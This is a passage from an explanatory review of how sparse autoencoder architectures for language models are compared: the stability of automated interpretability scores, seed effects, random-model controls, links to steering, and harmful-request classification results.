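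| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, scores were fairly stable when the wording changed, but a new draw or a new corpus made them close to useless for ranking features. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanation hardly changed, the team attributes the instability to the texts used for scoring.

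A low ICC across corpora is partly expected, because a feature for legal language may rarely activate on source code. However, the team also found that scores were unstable between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

A low ICC can also mean that the features barely differ. Across draws on Pythia, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 around averages of 0.61 to 0.63, so small changes could reorder the features. Average fuzzing scores lay between about 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. In the transcoder study by Paulo and colleagues, SAEs for the same Pythia model scored 72% to 75% on fuzzing. Those SAEs came from another site and were sparser, and the score was an accuracy rather than an AUC, but the gap illustrates how hard it is to interpret a fuzzing score without knowing the scoring procedure.

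### Which source gets the largest share

The appendix divides the variance as follows, in percent:

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
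| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The main text gives somewhat different figures. For simulation on Pythia, it attributes 59% to the draw and under 7% to architecture. For detection on Apertus, where architecture has its largest share, it attributes 50% to corpus and 11% to architecture. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but in both versions the four procedural choices together far outweigh architecture.

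The team also compared the architectures using Cohen's d. The largest difference on Pythia was in simulation, where the Matryoshka SAE scored below the ReLU SAE (d = −0.44). For the same pair, d was 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity. On Apertus, the reported averages and standard deviations imply that BatchTopK beat each of the other two on detection by a d of about 0.7, although the team describes all the Apertus differences as small. A d of 0.7 is closer to the usual benchmark for a large effect (0.8) than for a small one (0.2).

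### Averages are steadier than single features

The shares appear to combine two kinds of variation, as in the invented example. Average simulation scores on Pythia varied far less between corpora than between draws. If the shares reflected only changes in averages, the corpus share would be roughly a sixteenth of the draw share, but it is three quarters. The procedural shares must therefore also include changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the average. The architecture share can't include such changes, because two SAEs don't have the same features and only their averages can be compared. The five shares also add up to about 100%, which leaves no share for stable differences between features.

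For a comparison of architectures, what matters is how far the averages move. On Pythia, the gaps between the highest and lowest average were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Architecture | 0.154 | 0.021 |

By this measure, architecture affected both scores more than the explainer or the wording did, and it affected simulation scores about as much as the corpus did. On Apertus, average detection scores differed by 0.082 between architectures and by no more than 0.006 between draws, explainers or wordings.

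The draw remains a serious problem for simulation. Independent noise should nearly vanish in an average over more than 200 features, but the five averages on Pythia ran from −0.12 to 0.52. They also followed the same order on both models and had similar values:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
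| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

This pattern would be unlikely to appear in two unrelated language models if each feature had its own random draw, so something in each draw probably affected all features alike. For example, the same random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts. Such an effect would largely cancel out within a study that used one draw for all its architectures, but it alone could make scores in two papers with different draws differ by half a point.

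### The same SAE with two different averages

The scoring procedure is hard to hold fixed, and the same SAE can score differently in two experiments even when the dataset, explainer and scorer match. In the architecture experiment on Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.700 on detection, compared with 0.619 for Matryoshka and 0.618 for ReLU. The explainer experiment scored the same BatchTopK SAE, also on the Pile and with Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer, but BatchTopK averaged only 0.617 on detection. On simulation, it scored 0.508 in the architecture experiment, well below Matryoshka's 0.675, but 0.672 in the explainer experiment.

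The same SAE's scores differed between experiments by as much as they differed from the other architectures' scores. The experiments sampled their features separately, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap with samples of this size. The number of texts per feature may be a cause. On the Pile, only 130 of the 244 Apertus features in the corpus experiment had ten activating texts, and a score based on two or three texts is much noisier. The detection scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 in the architecture experiment and 0.05 in the explainer experiment, which would fit a difference in how the team handled features with few texts. An undocumented detail like this supports the paper's warning better than the variance shares do.

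The architectures were also badly matched in sparsity on Apertus. The published figures imply that about 4,080 of the ReLU SAE's features were active on each token, compared with about 160 for each of the other two. Apertus's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the ReLU SAE used nearly as many features as there were numbers to reconstruct. Even so, its averages were within 0.04 of Matryoshka's on all four scores. The small gap is less surprising for detection, because the team's version of that score largely ignores weak activations.

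### Many features, one training run

Automated studies have the statistical power that the human studies lacked. With n features from each SAE, the standard error of d is about √(2/n), and the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 times that. With 250 features, the standard error is 0.089 and the detectable difference is d = 0.25, compared with 0.40 for 100 features. The difference of −0.44 between Matryoshka and ReLU on Pythia is about five standard errors from zero if each SAE had 250 features, so it probably isn't due to which features the team sampled. For smaller differences, van der Ben and colleagues caution that failing to detect one does not prove that none exists.

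This calculation applies only to the SAEs the team scored. With one trained SAE per architecture, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or from the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Three architectures are also too few to estimate how much architectures vary in general. If these three were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance between architectures would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it.

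The seed strongly affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and just 30% of the features reappeared. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

Averages can be stable across training runs even when the individual features are not. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs at three layers were robust to a change of seed, but the check used only two seeds and did not cover interpretability scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), BatchTopK averaged 0.721 and JumpReLU 0.704 over three seeds at detecting known concepts with a single feature. The standard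 deviations between seeds were 0.026 and 0.031, so a single run of each could easily have reversed the order.

More features can't solve this problem, as the standard error of a difference between two architectures shows. With r trained SAEs per architecture and n features from each, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{seed}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{feature}}{rn}\right)}$$

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across features, and that an SAE's true average has a standard deviation of 0.01 across retrainings. With one SAE per architecture and 250 features scored from each, the difference between two architectures' averages has a standard error of 0.017. Scoring 25,000 features from each SAE instead reduces the standard error only to 0.014. Spreading the original 250 features over five trained SAEs per architecture reduces it to 0.011 without any more scoring, though training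 takes five times as long.

Seed-dependent features may also raise an SAE's score. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Such patterns are easy to describe, so an architecture that learned more of them could score well on a random sample of features while gaining little of use. (Groups of unstable features did cover reproducible low-dimensional structure, so they weren't simply noise.)

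### Random directions with a trained encoder

If a score is to rank good architectures, it should at least separate a trained SAE from one with random parts. Google DeepMind's random SAE of July 2024 scored well below trained ones, but it was random throughout. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with only some parts fixed at random values:

| Control | What stays random | What training can change |
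|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Each feature's direction | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction | The rest of the direction and the encoder |
| Frozen encoder | Each feature's encoder weights | The activation threshold and the decoder |

In the soft-frozen control, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction at this limit has 64% of its squared length along the starting direction and 36% elsewhere, so it can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a concept unrelated to the starting point.

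The SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. For 200 features from each SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the description to predict which of 100 new sequences activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

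The soft-frozen decoder control matches trained SAEs in interpretability, but the frozen encoder control does not, although Korznikov and colleagues say that their controls match. The score tests only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A soft-frozen SAE trains its encoder freely, so its high score shows that a feature can have interpretable activations without an accurate direction. The frozen encoder control is a better test of whether the score distinguishes random features from trained ones, and in most cases the score did.

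The claim of a match is also too strong given the team's other tests. Across three seeds, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at detecting known concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in the model's output in 20 of 30. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they can't be checked across seeds in the same way.

The result still complicates rankings of architectures. Mostly freezing the decoder directions lowered the BatchTopK SAE's explained variance from 0.85 to 0.79, but lowered its interpretability score by only 0.02. At the same layer of the same model, the interpretability scores of the four architectures in the C2R study differed by at most 0.0014. Equal interpretability scores therefore can't show that two architectures have equally good decoder directions, which matter for using features to change a model's behaviour.

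Architectures that reconstruct activations equally well can still differ greatly in how many true directions they recover. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more frequent than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. The team attributes TopK's advantage to the simplified setup, because on real activations its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other architectures. They collected no interpretability scores for the artificial data, so it is unknown whether TopK would have scored higher.

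### Random language models

Another control randomises the language model but leaves the SAE training unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the original token embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. They also used the models as they were before training.

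Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the trained version was more clearly ahead. The team reports the scores only as curves, without averages. With 100 features per SAE, a comparison at one layer could reliably detect only effect sizes (d) of about 0.40 or larger, so a smaller difference may exist even where the curves overlap.

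As a check, the researchers replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a token occurred. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance. Ordinary random models still give each token a consistent embedding, which may be why an SAE can find single-token features in them, as one did in Anthropic's shuffled model of 2023.

The researchers tested this explanation with the *entropy* of each feature's activations over tokens:

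$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise. The interpretability score did not show this difference.

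Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models. Both kinds of control suggest that automated scores can be used to identify incoherent features but not trivial ones. Entropy, like Anthropic's complexity rating, could show whether an architecture scores well only because its features are simple.

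### Checking a comparison before trusting it

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *stability check* in which researchers repeat the scoring several times while varying one factor, preferably the draw because that takes little effort. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features in two runs overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. For detection on Pythia, rewording the explanations kept about nine of the ten best features in the top ten, while a new draw kept fewer than one on average. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model.

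The check suits someone who wants to pick individual features, for instance to steer a model. It can be too strict for comparing architectures, because averages may be stable even when single scores are not. It can also be too lenient, because it doesn't involve retraining the SAEs. A more direct test would repeat the whole comparison with new draws and new training seeds and count how often the same architecture scores best.

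The team also asks that every paper report the corpus, the number of activating examples and the method for choosing them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It asks that papers comparing architectures also report the scorer, the L0 of each SAE, and the number of SAEs trained per architecture.

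## What choices of architecture have rested on

Human ratings were little help in choosing between the newer architectures, so developers chose mostly on reconstruction error, training compute and control over how features activate. They used ratings mainly to check that a new architecture had not made features much harder to interpret.

### Reconstruction, cost and convenience

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend their architecture for its lower reconstruction error and more efficient training. A JumpReLU SAE needs one forward and one backward pass per training step, and its activation function treats each feature separately. A gated SAE needs an extra decoder pass, and a TopK SAE has to partly sort the pre-activations to find the K largest. The sorting may add little training time in practice, because the team trained its TopK SAEs with an approximate method that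 was much faster and gave similar results.

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, an open collection from August 2024 of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They cited its slightly better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction, and its ability to use more features on some tokens than on others. The computing power needed for training matters a lot in a project this large. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. The work took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

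In the same month, after its tests did not distinguish the new variants, Anthropic suggested that ease of use, robustness at larger scales and ease of circuit analysis (tracing a computation through features) might matter more. It did not report how the variants compared on any of these. Its later recipe combined JumpReLU with the tanh penalty it had previously rejected.

### Releases since 2024

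Developers still disagree on the architecture:

| Collection | Released | Language models | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK |

When McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2, they again described JumpReLU as a slight improvement in the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction. The JumpReLU paper had compared it only with gated and TopK SAEs, so its results don't show whether JumpReLU also beats BatchTopK. McDougall and colleagues had a second reason, which was that they could adapt the sparsity penalty. Theirs is

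$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,(L_0 - L^*)^2$$

where $L^*$ is the L0 they want. The penalty is zero at the target and grows when the SAE uses too many or too few features. This gives JumpReLU much of TopK's original convenience, because the experimenter can choose L0 in advance, but the number of active features can still vary between tokens. JumpReLU also let the team add its separate penalty on very frequent features.

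Google DeepMind gave a different reason for using Matryoshka training, saying that it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws. Earlier in 2025, Smith and colleagues had praised it for substantial progress against feature absorption. Researchers can measure this known fault directly, so they can tell whether a new design reduces it. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

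They recommend the skip path for their transcoders, which lowered reconstruction error at a given L0. It also let fewer features account for the same share of a traced computation, although the published comparison covers only one prompt.

The team used an automated score instead of human raters, and compared activation frequencies, dictionary sizes and L0 levels rather than architectures. Features that activated more often scored slightly lower. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 reduced reconstruction error but did not significantly affect the scores. The team wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

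Qwen-Scope, by Deng, Wang and colleagues, contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven language models. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen lists TopK SAEs at all 48 layers, each with 131,072 features and K = 100. The intended uses include steering the model's output, classifying and generating data, and analysing test sets.

The leading architectures are also similar. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes both BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art. After training a BatchTopK SAE, the paper turns it into a JumpReLU SAE by replacing the batch limit with one threshold for all features, so the choice between the two is mainly a choice of training method.

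Researchers who use a published collection of SAEs have to use the architecture its developers chose. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, uses TopK SAEs for Llama and Qwen but JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma, all with about 50 active features per token. An early choice of architecture can therefore shape research for years, even if its original advantage was slight.

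### Checking and ranking

Anthropic described its August 2024 tests as "derisking" the new variants, and the JumpReLU paper used its ratings to argue that better reconstruction had not reduced interpretability. In both cases the ratings were a check for a loss of interpretability large enough to make the new architecture a bad choice. Ranking good architectures would require detecting the differences between them, which may be tiny.

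How large a loss in readability is acceptable depends on what else the new architecture improves. Suppose an old SAE has an L0 of 100 and 60% of the features active on a typical token are readable, which leaves 40 unreadable features per token. A new SAE with an L0 of 50 and only 50% of active features readable leaves 25, so it might be the better choice despite the loss of 10 percentage points.

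The table shows roughly how many human ratings each use needs for an 80% chance of success, assuming that about 60% of answers are "Yes" and, for the check, that the two architectures are in fact equal.

| Use | Size of difference | Ratings per architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Check that rules out a loss | 15 percentage points | 130 |
| Check that rules out a loss | 10 percentage points | 300 |
| Ranking of two architectures | 5 percentage points | 1,500 |
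| Ranking of two architectures | 2 percentage points | 9,400 |

The JumpReLU study, with 135 ratings per architecture, was therefore about the right size for a check with a 15-point margin, but far too small for a ranking. Ranking five architectures would take even more ratings because it involves ten pairwise comparisons. Correcting for ten tests raises the number needed to detect a 5-point gap to about 2,550 ratings per architecture, or almost 13,000 in total.

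Very frequent features were the original problem with the tanh penalty, and a random sample would mostly miss them, so a check would also need an extra sample of these features.

### Interpretability and steering

Even a precise ranking by interpretability would be of limited use if more interpretable features were no better for practical work. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, from October 2025, tested whether higher interpretability means better steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. It covered 90 SAEs, spanning five architectures (ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six sparsity levels on three language models.

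The researchers measured interpretability with SAEBench's score. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0. The researchers tested 100 features per SAE on ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result.

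Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Without ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure includes pairs with very different sparsity. At matched sparsity, the average τ was only 0.165, which corresponds to agreement on about 58% of pairs, and its interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.36). The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and disappeared at an L0 of 520 or more.

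Even the matched figure does not isolate the effect of architecture. Each sparsity level has 15 SAEs, five for each of three language models, which makes 105 pairs. Only 30 of these compare two architectures on the same model. The other 75 also reflect differences between the models, so the link between interpretability and steering could be stronger or weaker when only the architecture changes.

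If the τ of 0.165 is roughly right, choosing an SAE by interpretability improves steering only a little. If both scores are normally distributed, that τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.26. Picking the most interpretable of five SAEs would then give steering performance about 0.3 standard deviations above a random pick, on average, compared with about 1.16 for picking the best using a perfect measure of steering. Noise in the steering scores probably weakened the measured correlation, so the true benefit may be somewhat larger.

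A weak link is plausible, because steering uses a feature's decoder direction, which the interpretability score doesn't test.

### Among the most useful features

Many features have little effect on the output when researchers amplify them. The same study therefore looked for features that do have an effect, using the model's confidence in its k most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

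Here $p_j$ is the probability of token j. The researchers amplified one feature at a time and kept those that changed $C_k$ the most in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. These scores are still low, since the maximum is 2. The researchers tried several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, so some of the increase may come from that selection.

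They report that the link with interpretability then vanished, with a τ of −0.069 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). However, this τ relates interpretability to the *percentage gain* in steering, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose SAE A improves from 0.10 to 0.30, and the more interpretable SAE B improves from 0.20 to 0.40. B steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and A's is 200%, so this pair lowers τ.

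Selecting features helped the more interpretable SAEs no more than the others. This result doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the most useful features. Testing that claim would require comparing the selected features' interpretability scores with their steering scores.

### Results on downstream tasks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others.

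A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector, was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature generally did much worse. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

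SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed.

Together with negative results from other groups, this led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. The team recommended that future work focus "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on the limitations that make SAEs less useful in practice. The results are evidence against relying on SAEs for this task, but they don't show whether another architecture would have done better, because the experiments used only JumpReLU SAEs (Gemma Scope SAEs and versions trained on chat data).

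Sam Marks argued that such experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, a question that is not specific to SAEs. He disagreed that they test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or decompose activations completely, because even a perfect decomposition into readable concepts might not make a classifier with few features generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought it fairer to let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use.

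Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, answered that he changed his mind because of several failed tasks and known faults such as absorption. He added that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that the size of the gap between SAEs and linear probes suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

### Ratings or tasks

In August 2024, Anthropic raised the concern that a new variant might achieve a lower L0 only because its training targets L0 more directly, without giving better features. This is one reason to keep ratings as a check, since they can reveal a serious loss of readability that would not show up in L0 or reconstruction error. Ratings matter most when a person has to read the features, as when Smith and colleagues searched for flaws in their data.

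Interpretability scores predicted steering only weakly, so someone choosing an SAE for steering or classification has a stronger reason to test it on that task directly. But a single task is a narrow basis for choosing an architecture for general use. Smith and colleagues found it hard to decide how much to conclude from one success or failure, since a task may happen to suit SAEs well or badly.

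The two approaches can be combined by measuring how well people use features to do a task. Researchers could plant known flaws in several datasets, give blinded participants features from two architectures, and count how many flaws the participants find in an hour. The result would be easier to act on than a difference in average ratings, because it would show how much useful work each architecture's features let a person do.
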